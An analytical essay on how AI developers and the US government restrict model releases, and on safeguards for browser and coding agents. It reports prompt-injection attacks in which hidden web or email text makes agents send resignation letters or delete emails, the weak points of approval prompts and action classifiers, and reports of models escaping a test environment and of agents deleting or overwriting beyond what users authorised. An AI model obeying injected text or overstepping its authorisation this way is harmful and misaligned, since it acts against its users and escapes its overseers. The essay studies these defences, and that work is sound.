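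OpenAI said it released the models in phases because the government had asked it to and because tests can't cover every way that people might use a model or combine it with other tools. The second reason alone might have led to a staged release, but probably not to one in which officials reviewed the customer list. OpenAI said this arrangement shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others who needed them, but accepted it as the quickest way to a general release.

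The preview was also meant to test whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. It was much better suited to testing the second, because twenty trusted organisations would soon notice if a classifier kept interrupting their work but would have little reason to attack it.

Evidence about misuse had to come from people and programs trying to break the safeguards. OpenAI had used over 700,000 GPU hours, the same as running 1,000 chips for 29 days, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. Human testers kept testing the safeguards during the preview.

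### From 20 customers to everyone

On the evening of 7 July, OpenAI announced that all three models would be generally available on 9 July. It also began widening the preview around the world, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. CAISI had run more tests in the meantime, and OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions.

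A source told Axios that the administration had approved OpenAI's release. A White House official denied it, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official was right that the order requires no permission, but OpenAI had limited its release at the government's request and widened it after the government's tests.

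It isn't clear whether those tests changed the product. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI was restricting access for high-risk entities and in high-risk places, and requiring security keys or similar hardware for its most specialised cybersecurity models, but OpenAI may have planned these measures anyway. The 700,000 hours of automated testing aren't evidence either way, because OpenAI had already reported that figure when the preview began.

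Before the preview, Altman told staff he hoped to release GPT-5.6 widely a "couple of weeks later", and OpenAI did. The tests may simply have gone well. But neither OpenAI nor the government had announced which test results would extend the preview, so outsiders can't tell from the timing how much the tests mattered.

In OpenAI's August comparison of its access tiers, Sol with ordinary safeguards completed hardly any of the advanced requests. That is some reassurance about the decision, but the result came a month after the public got the model.

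### A framework the public can't read

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor. On 4 August they presented it at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish it.

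Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. However, a person familiar with the briefing said officials hadn't clearly defined either condition. Companies submit a nearly launch-ready version for up to 30 days, and officials from several agencies review it in a high-security environment that logs access in detail.

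The framework seems to leave out models with downloadable weights. This is awkward because many of the models that most worry US officials come from Chinese developers who release the weights. The omission could help or hurt American developers of open models, who face fewer obstacles before release but may lose customers to closed models that the government has examined.

Google had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before releasing it in July. Anthropic had already promised official testers early access after the Fable 5 shutdown.

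The best-documented review under the new framework is of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI submitted it voluntarily, and Altman called the review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the review the company's "standard testing process" with the government but declined to explain what that involved.

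The order suggests a maximum of 30 days, but the length of Astra's review is hard to infer from its release date because OpenAI had also delayed the model to add its own safeguards. It did so after some of its models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Brockman said the government hadn't asked for any changes to Astra. The Next Web (2026) considered this weak reassurance because Astra didn't need the government's approval. That is formally true, but a request from the White House had been enough to change the GPT-5.6 release, and officials could have made another if they had been seriously worried about Astra. A bigger problem is that the public has only OpenAI's account of what the reviewers concluded.

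Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak and then, within days, to paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Its strongest cybersecurity abilities stayed restricted to a small group of trusted testers. As far as is known, officials didn't approve Astra's customers one by one. If they didn't, the government restricted Sol more tightly than Astra, even though OpenAI considered Sol less dangerous. This may be because officials were improvising in June and had a procedure by September.

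The government also still influences who gets Anthropic's Mythos models through the limits on foreign partners and the joint review of applications for Specialized Access.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order does not require developers or officials to disclose which models are reviewed or for how long, so outsiders depend on what each company chooses to announce.

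### Should the government be able to narrow a release?

The US government pressed OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6, while OpenAI asked for a wider release. Users, customers and other companies that press a developer usually want more access.

OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but it had just seen the government force Anthropic's best models off the market. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". It adds that AI companies want government contracts, which gives them another reason to cooperate. Fear of the same treatment can't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, because Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

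The first argument for government involvement is national security. Lutnick wanted the relevant agencies to test the model before the public could use it. Trump's adviser David Sacks blamed Dario Amodei for alarming Washington about Mythos but conceded there was "some truth" to the concern, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Officials may also know about attacks and targets unknown to a company's testers.

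A government review can also check a developer's self-interest. OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, ran the tests, decided that Sol hadn't crossed it, and stood to earn money from a wide release. OpenAI may have been right, but a second opinion from someone who doesn't sell the model is valuable. Anthropic accepted this in principle even during the Fable shutdown.

Many critics of the GPT-5.6 arrangement also want oversight, but with a legal basis. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, described the customer approvals as "No law. No process. No oversight." Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Adam Thierer of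 the R Street think tank, who is generally wary of regulation, expects the arrangement to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

The government has a reasonable case for keeping some of the details secret. Foreign intelligence services could learn from published tests which abilities the US fears most, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. But these risks don't explain why the public can't know how officials judge customers, how long they may take, or how a rejected company can appeal.

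Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. OpenAI got a request and a two-week preview, whereas Anthropic, which had been feuding with the administration, got a binding order. The cases did differ in relevant ways, since OpenAI had shown officials its model in advance, while Anthropic's was already public when officials learned of the jailbreak. The government may have treated both companies fairly, but nobody can check this without a published standard. Nor can anyone check whether it was fair to give 20 customers access while their competitors waited. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were also largely left out of the preview of the framework, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published.

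The delay to defenders was modest, because they waited only 13 days for GPT-5.6 and many could use other capable models in the meantime. Such delays could become more serious if they happened with every model. If each model spent the full 30 days with the government and another two weeks with approved customers, most defenders would wait 44 days, about a fifth of the seven-month lead that IAPS estimated American models had over Chinese ones.

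RUSI contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act, a published law that lets regulators demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. The EU doesn't approve models before release either, but developers there can read the law that applies to them. An American developer that wasn't part of the August briefing may have to decide whether to volunteer for a process it hasn't seen.

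## Browser agents: limits on users, websites and actions

Checking customers, as OpenAI and the government did for GPT-5.6, guards against dishonest users. It offers much less protection for a *browser agent*, a model that works on websites for its user, because a stranger's web page can mislead the agent even when the user is honest. Anthropic launched its browser agent in August 2025 with 1,000 users, a list of blocked websites, and a rule that the agent ask before taking risky actions. A year later, every paying customer could use it, and by default it screened most of its own actions instead of asking. OpenAI loosened its limits over roughly the same period.

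### How a web page can hijack an agent

A browser agent looks at a page, decides what to do, clicks or types, and looks again. In an example from Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, a user asks for a budget spreadsheet, and Claude opens several suppliers' websites, reads the invoices and fills in the amounts. Claude uses the user's existing logins, so it can do much of what the user could do on those sites.

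The agent also has to read text that strangers wrote. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document in the hope that the agent will follow them. Unlike a jailbreak, in which the user attacks the model's safeguards, an injection is an attack on the user through the model, and the user may never see the hidden text.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which a user wanted an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a malicious email in the inbox and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

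### The pilot of Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome, which Anthropic later renamed Claude in Chrome, is an extension for Google's browser. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic invited 1,000 subscribers to Max, one of its paid plans, to try it. The company wanted testers who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose work was not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive.

Anthropic blocked Claude's browser agent from websites with financial services, adult content or pirated content. Users could grant or withdraw permission for each of the other sites. The agent was also supposed to ask for approval before publishing content, making a purchase or sharing personal data. An experimental autonomous mode skipped many of these approval requests but kept some safeguards for highly sensitive actions.

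Anthropic measured the danger with 123 test cases built from 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, Claude followed instructions in a malicious message and deleted a user's emails. Anthropic also tried four types of attack specific to browsers, and the safeguards cut their success rate from 35.7% to zero.

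All these tests used autonomous mode, so nobody was checking the agent's actions. A user who read every confirmation request would probably have stopped some of the attacks. But SiliconANGLE (2025) warned that computer users eventually fall into "automation bias" and stop paying attention to such requests.

Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called 11.2% a catastrophic failure rate. He thought Anthropic had been more open about the risks than anyone else, but he doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about them. I think he was right about a general release, but the rate is easier to defend for 1,000 volunteers who knew the risk and couldn't use the agent on their bank's website.

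### From 1,000 users to every subscriber

Anthropic then widened access in a staged release. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* give the dates up to December 2025.

| Date | Who could use it | Attack success published with that step |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | None in the release notes |
| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | None in the release notes |
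| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% to 2.4%, depending on the model |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans | None in the release notes |
| 26 August 2026 | General availability on all paid plans | 0% to 0.3% for the newest models, on a harder test |

For the November figures, Anthropic used an automated attacker that tried and combined many known techniques, with 100 attempts in each test environment. Of the attacks each model encountered, 1.4% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.4% against the faster Haiku 4.5, which had been the extension's default model since October.

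Anthropic also tested the original safeguards against the same attacker, so the results are comparable. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 10.7% of the time with the old safeguards and 2.0% with the new ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from the system around the model. Even so, Anthropic wrote that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

The agent's autonomy grew along with its number of users. From November, a user could approve a plan once and let Claude carry it out without further questions, or schedule a task to repeat. All paid plans had access by December, so the main change in August 2026 was to the agent's autonomy.

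Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes two checks that support this change. Probes, small detectors that Anthropic trains to spot injections, scan incoming web content and warn Claude about anything suspicious. Before each action runs, a safety classifier compares it with the user's original request and blocks it if the two don't match. Anthropic took this second check from its coding tool, Claude Code.

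Anthropic replaced the old injection test because none of its attacks succeeded against the newest models, even without the probes and classifier. The new test uses stronger attacks from professional testers. With the probes and classifier running, none of these attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic reviewed the successful attacks by hand and judged them all low severity.

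### Do lower attack rates justify wider access?

On the harder test, Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 failed 16.7% of the time, compared with the 1.4% Anthropic had reported for the model that November. Anthropic had since changed the model's settings and the grading, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the stronger attacks probably account for much of the gap. The failure rate depends on the attacks in the test, and real attackers keep looking for better ones, so the zero rates from August 2026 could look just as optimistic a year later.

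Zero successful attacks is also weaker evidence of safety when the test is small. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the model succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, a model with a true failure rate of 2.3% would show no successful attacks about one time in 20.

An injection that rarely works is still likely to succeed eventually if attackers can keep trying, as with the earlier classifier that misses 1% of harmful requests. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, the attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300.

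Real attempts aren't independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks by the security company Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt.

| Attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured by Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The measured success rate rises more slowly with repeated attempts than the simple formula predicts, presumably because some situations are easy to exploit and others resist attack however often the attacker tries. Even so, an attacker was 13 times as likely to succeed with 100 attempts as with one. Later models also resisted repeated attempts better. On a Gray Swan test, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

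An attacker can also spread attempts across many people. If 100 people's agents read the same malicious page and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect one victim. This matters when a company decides how widely to release an agent. Suppose each user's agent meets one attack a year. With 1,000 users and an 11.2% success rate, 112 attacks succeed. With 100,000 users and a 1.4% rate, 1,400 do. Each user faces one-eighth the risk, but there are more than 12 times as many victims. A larger group of users is also a more attractive target.

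A lower attack success rate is a good reason for one person to feel safer using the agent, but a weaker reason to give it to many more people. Anthropic would also need to know how often users meet real attacks, which none of the published percentages measures, and how much damage the successful ones do.

Before the pilot, Anthropic said it wanted to test more kinds of attack and get the rates "much closer to zero" before widening access, but it didn't name a number. The September steps are the hardest to defend by that standard, because access grew at least tenfold and the release notes report no new attack rate. A large measured improvement supported the November step. The evidence for August 2026 was better still, particularly for the increase in autonomy, because Anthropic had tested the automatic checks that were replacing the user's approval.

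### ChatGPT agent and Atlas

OpenAI relied more on supervision at first. Its ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, used a browser on a remote computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a "Watch Mode" for sensitive situations, such as when the agent was logged into an email or bank account. In this mode, the agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

OpenAI also trained the agent to ask the user for confirmation before sending an email or completing a purchase. In tests, it asked before 91% of the actions that required confirmation, which OpenAI considered an underestimate. It asked before every financial transaction. These tests covered accidental mistakes, such as buying the wrong product, so they don't show whether an agent under attack would still ask.

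In prompt injection tests, the model ignored irrelevant instructions in 95% of the visual-browser tests based on attacks that testers had found. But it resisted only 78% of attempts to steal data already in the conversation, and 67% of those where it would have had to fetch the data first. A version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browser agent, had scored higher on both, with 80% and 75%. These scores are for the model alone, without the filters and confirmations around it. OpenAI also switched off the agent's memory, so that an attacker couldn't steal what ChatGPT remembered about the user.

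In October 2025 OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers could let an agent act in the browser. The agent couldn't download files, run code, install extensions or use saved passwords. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* adds that the agent paused on some sensitive sites, such as bank sites, to make sure the user was watching. Users could also choose a logged-out mode, in which the agent had no access to their accounts unless they specifically approved it.

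Within two days, several people had posted on social media examples of successful prompt injections against Atlas, according to Fortune (2025). In December, OpenAI found a new class of attacks using its automated attacker and retrained the agent to resist them. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. It advised users to stay logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully, and give the agent narrow tasks.

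OpenAI closed Atlas on 9 August 2026, as it had announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. The Next Web (2026) called the closure a reshuffle, because similar features moved into the ChatGPT desktop app and a cloud browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page now directs users to ChatGPT Work, which includes that cloud browser.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* said that the browser worked only on public pages and that a task would stop if a site required a login or payment. By late 2026, the updated help page described an agent that works on signed-in sites and stays signed in for later tasks. Notebookcheck pointed out that OpenAI's documentation had ruled this out until recently. The help page gives no attack rate or test result to explain the change.

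OpenAI added protections for the login. A separate model checks the page for signs of phishing, and the user types the password into a form that the agent can't see. These measures protect the password, but an attacker who hijacks an agent that is already signed in doesn't need it.

The new arrangement also requires less supervision than Watch Mode did. A task can continue after the user has closed the computer, though ChatGPT should still stop and ask before making a payment or taking another action that is hard to reverse. This is much more convenient, but it depends on the system recognising which steps need approval.

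OpenAI now also offers an agent in people's ordinary browsers. On 15 October 2026 it updated its Chrome extension, which had 7 million users, to let ChatGPT send messages, fill in forms and download files in tabs where the user is signed in, according to Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026). ChatGPT asks before using each new site unless the user turns that off. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* documentation marks the setting that allows all sites as "Elevated Risk".

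### What the limits prevent when an attack succeeds

If prompt injection can't be fully solved, some attacks will succeed, and the damage will depend on what the agent is able to do.

| Limit | What it can still prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-out use | Access to the user's accounts | False answers, misuse of forms on public sites |
| Blocked sites | Misuse of those sites, such as a bank's | Theft of data from any other site |
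| A short list of approved sites | Visits to a site the attacker controls | Misuse of an approved site, such as sending data by email |
| Confirmation of risky actions | Purchases or messages that an attentive user rejects | Actions the system doesn't recognise as risky, careless approvals |
| A ban on permanent deletion | Loss of files and emails | Copying them |

Suppose one of those 100 attempts gets the agent to try to send the user's confidential emails to a stranger. Keeping the agent logged out would help, because it couldn't open the inbox. A confirmation request would also help if the user read it before the message was sent. Blocking bank websites would not.

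A limit is more dependable if software outside the model enforces it. A site block can still work when a prompt injection has fooled the agent, whereas an injection might make an agent that has only been trained to ask for confirmation stop asking. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* mixes the two kinds of limit. Its list of prohibited actions includes making purchases, which software could block, and "completing instructions from emails or web content", which is what a successful injection makes the agent do.

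Anthropic's documents also conflict on purchases. The permissions guide prohibits them in every mode, while the August 2026 announcement of the new side panel says Claude asks the user first. Users can't tell from these documents whether a hijacked agent could buy something if they approved it, or couldn't buy anything at all.

The limits on sites have also loosened. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists adult and pirated content as blocked, but Claude now asks for permission on financial sites. The guide reports an attack success rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8 in one internal test, but still strongly advises against using the agent for financial accounts, medical information or work accounts with sensitive company data. Yet Anthropic promotes the extension for internal dashboards and supplier portals, which often contain such data.

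Users can also turn off most of the protection. In "Skip all approvals" mode, Claude acts without asking and no automatic check reviews its actions. Anthropic recommends this mode only for people who completely trust everything involved in the task, but it is hard to judge what to trust when an attack may be invisible.

Businesses have firmer controls. Administrators can restrict Claude to a list of approved sites, and on OpenAI's Enterprise and Edu plans they can set site rules that staff can't override. But Digital Matters found that OpenAI's rules apply only to the Chrome extension, not when ChatGPT operates the browser through Computer Use, a feature that lets it control applications on the user's computer. An administrator who has blocked the payroll site in the extension would have to restrict Computer Use as well.

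Both companies also offer a browser that is separate from the user's own. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* explains that Claude's built-in browser gets nothing from the user's browser unless the user chooses to share it. Users therefore get much of the benefit of logged-out use without having to remember to log out, at least until they sign the agent in to an account such as email.

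## Coding agents: how much they may do without approval

A coding agent runs commands as well as writing software, so it can delete files, publish private code or change a live database. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to require approval for every edit and command. Since August 2026, a classifier like the one in Anthropic's browser agent has made most of those approval decisions. Anthropic argued that people were approving requests without reading them. It has fairly good evidence for this, but much weaker evidence that experienced users catch dangerous actions in some other way.

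### The settings in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes.

| Mode | What Claude can do without asking | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Read files | Sensitive work |
| Accept edits | Also edit, copy and move files in the project | Code the user will review afterwards |
| Plan | Read and explore, but not edit until the user approves a plan | Getting to know a codebase |
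| Auto | Everything the classifier doesn't block | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Only what the user approved in advance | Automated scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Isolated machines |

Users can add their own rules, such as always allowing the command that runs the tests or always forbidding the one that sends code to the company's shared repository. Rules that forbid an action apply in every mode, including bypass. Anthropic stresses that the Claude Code program, not the model, enforces users' rules, so they hold whatever Claude tries to do.

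Rules that let an agent run commands without approval are easy to make too broad. Someone tired of approving test scripts might allow every command that begins with "python", but this would also let the agent run a Python script that deletes a folder.

A sandbox limits what Claude's actions can reach, while the permission mode controls whether Claude asks before acting. If the sandbox has no network access, Claude can't send the code to a stranger even if the user carelessly approves the attempt. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, sandboxes take upkeep because users have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

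Anthropic has relaxed even the last few approval prompts. In September 2026, the agent had to ask in every mode before deleting a critical folder, such as the user's home folder. By late November, users in bypass mode could turn that prompt off.

### A scale of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | How the agent works |
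|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request while the user plans and decides |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Does most of the work but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or needs approval for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything alone while the user watches the logs and holds an off switch |

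Such scales are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these five levels to rate the agents that organisations build for themselves, and traces the idea to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely.

Feng and his co-authors argue that autonomy is a design choice, not an automatic result of capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult the user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. They also distinguish autonomy from *agency*, which depends on what the agent's tools let it do. An agent that does sums all day without supervision, using only a calculator, has high autonomy but low agency.

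This distinction is useful for Claude Code, where the permission mode mostly sets autonomy and the sandbox limits agency. An agent working unattended in a sealed sandbox may well be safer than one that asks before acting but has the password to a live database.

Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate with a given model, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent with a written argument that it stays at or below that level. An outside body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or METR, would test the agent privately and issue the certificate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, so the developer would have to renew it. A minor update might get a quicker review.

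To find an agent's level, testers would first run it on a set of tasks without help. If it succeeded often enough, it would be at level 5. If it didn't, they would let a user approve actions, then offer advice, and so on until it succeeded. One weakness of this test is that an agent could fail alone either because its developer made it wait for approval or because it isn't very good. Both kinds of agent would get the same low level, but the second might cause a lot of damage while failing.

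Certificates would also be awkward for a product like Claude Code, whose users can change modes with a keystroke. In plan mode the user is roughly a consultant, while in bypass mode they are close to an observer, though they can still interrupt. A certificate for the whole product would have to reflect its least restrictive mode. A certificate for each mode would be more informative, but users could still switch between modes.

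Feng and his co-authors ask how designers can keep the approver's role from becoming "meaningless rubber stamping". They point out that an agent that needs only one easy approval may be about as risky as one that needs none.

### Do people read the requests?

*Approval fatigue* means that people who must approve many requests stop paying attention to them. In early 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

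A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 3% of commands were objectionable, a perfectly careful reader would also approve 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which is stronger evidence against carelessness. But people can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety, and a routine command gives them less to disagree with.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it.

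About 17% of testers caught the command early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because five out of six testers missed the command even when they were fresh. Some may not have understood it. Others may have thought nothing in a test environment was worth protecting, in which case they would have been more careful with their own code. However, knowing that they were being evaluated should have made them more careful during the test.

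Many people had stopped receiving approval prompts at all. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule letting some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed general-purpose tools such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Anthropic also found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, so it's understandable that they would want fewer interruptions.

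### Interrupting instead of approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) argues from millions of interactions that experienced users might have found a better way to supervise. Claude classified the interactions because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but could study only one action at a time for agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models.

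People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners check each action beforehand, whereas experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

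The Decoder wrote that experienced users don't intervene much more often than newcomers. Anthropic lists other explanations for the increase. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and by default the product required newcomers to approve each action, so they had less need to interrupt.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stopped Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People also interrupted because they had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but most of the interruptions seem to have been for steering the work, which is a different skill from spotting a dangerous command.

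People also have to interrupt an agent in time to prevent damage. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but a command can delete a database in one second. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people are likely to watch a screen for that long.

Oversight also seems to decrease as tasks get more complex. For agents built by other companies, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

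The two readings are compatible. The evidence for approval fatigue shows that asking about every action gives weak protection. The study also shows that many experienced users remain engaged with the work, but not that their interruptions stop dangerous actions. To test this directly, researchers could plant a dangerous command in an auto-approved session, as the August experiment did with a prompt, and record how many experienced users stop it in time.

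Anthropic concluded in February that regulators shouldn't require human approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The August experiment supports that advice. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this advice, because the company sells an agent that is more useful when it doesn't stop for approval.

### Letting a classifier decide

Anthropic launched auto mode by late March 2026, at first only for customers who opted in. The company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a middle path between approving every action and skipping all checks.

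Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude can read and search files freely, and it can edit files inside the project because developers can review and undo those edits. Auto mode applies the user's narrow permission rules but ignores broad ones, such as "allow anything in Python", because these would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

Other actions, including shell commands and anything that touches the network, go through a quick classifier check that errs towards blocking. If this check flags an action, the classifier reasons about it more carefully. It must determine whether the user authorised that particular action, not just whether it relates to the user's goal. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code), and Claude tries to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier should block this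 because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's commands, but not Claude's explanations or the content Claude has read. Claude therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and text on a malicious web page can't reach it directly. After a block, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer method. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

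Anthropic tested the system before launch.

| Test | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by staff's agents: harmless ones blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes about 95% of the false positives but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure because it comes from mistakes Claude really made, but 52 cases is a small sample. If they are representative, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

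In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, it might treat a request to tidy a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action, and recommended it mainly to people who were skipping the checks altogether.

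Five months later, on 14 August, auto mode also became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans. By late November it was the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations set up to handle American health records.

In the spring, Anthropic justified the classifier by comparing it with having no checks, and in August by comparing it with the average user. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and they rejected only six that it had allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total to just 943.

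This is better evidence than developers usually offer for loosening a limit, because Anthropic tested the old safeguard and its replacement on the same commands. But Anthropic also designed the study and had commercial reasons to want longer sessions. According to Anthropic, auto mode users on business plans ship about 25% more code changes, although keener developers may also be more likely to choose auto mode.

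Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These shares don't show which mode is safer overall, because they leave out how often sessions in each mode were flagged, and because people may choose different modes for different kinds of work.

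As with browser agents, heavier use could cancel out a lower failure rate. In the experiment, the testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands and the classifier 11%, so if people gave Claude eight times as much equally risky work, about as many dangerous commands would run as before. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. The volume of work is probably growing, though not necessarily ninefold.

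The new default also didn't apply to everyone. People who had never chosen a setting moved automatically from manual approval, the most cautious setting, to auto mode. Those who had chosen another default kept it, and some got a one-time suggestion to switch. Anyone who started Claude Code with the command that skips all checks still skipped them. These users stood to gain the most from auto mode, but they had to opt in.

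Auto mode also weakens a safeguard, because Anthropic nudges Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask for clarification. In February, Anthropic had called such stops an important kind of oversight. The earlier study found that Claude made them more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

### Attacks on the classifier, and OpenAI's equivalent

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier by inserting harmful actions into real coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. On a second set of attacks, which Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

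OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode without that check. In July 2026 a company called Trajectory Labs tested both products for Anthropic with 72 prompt injection scenarios, running each ten times.

| Agent | Successful attacks with automatic review | Successful attacks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | 0% | 0.09% on average |
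| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

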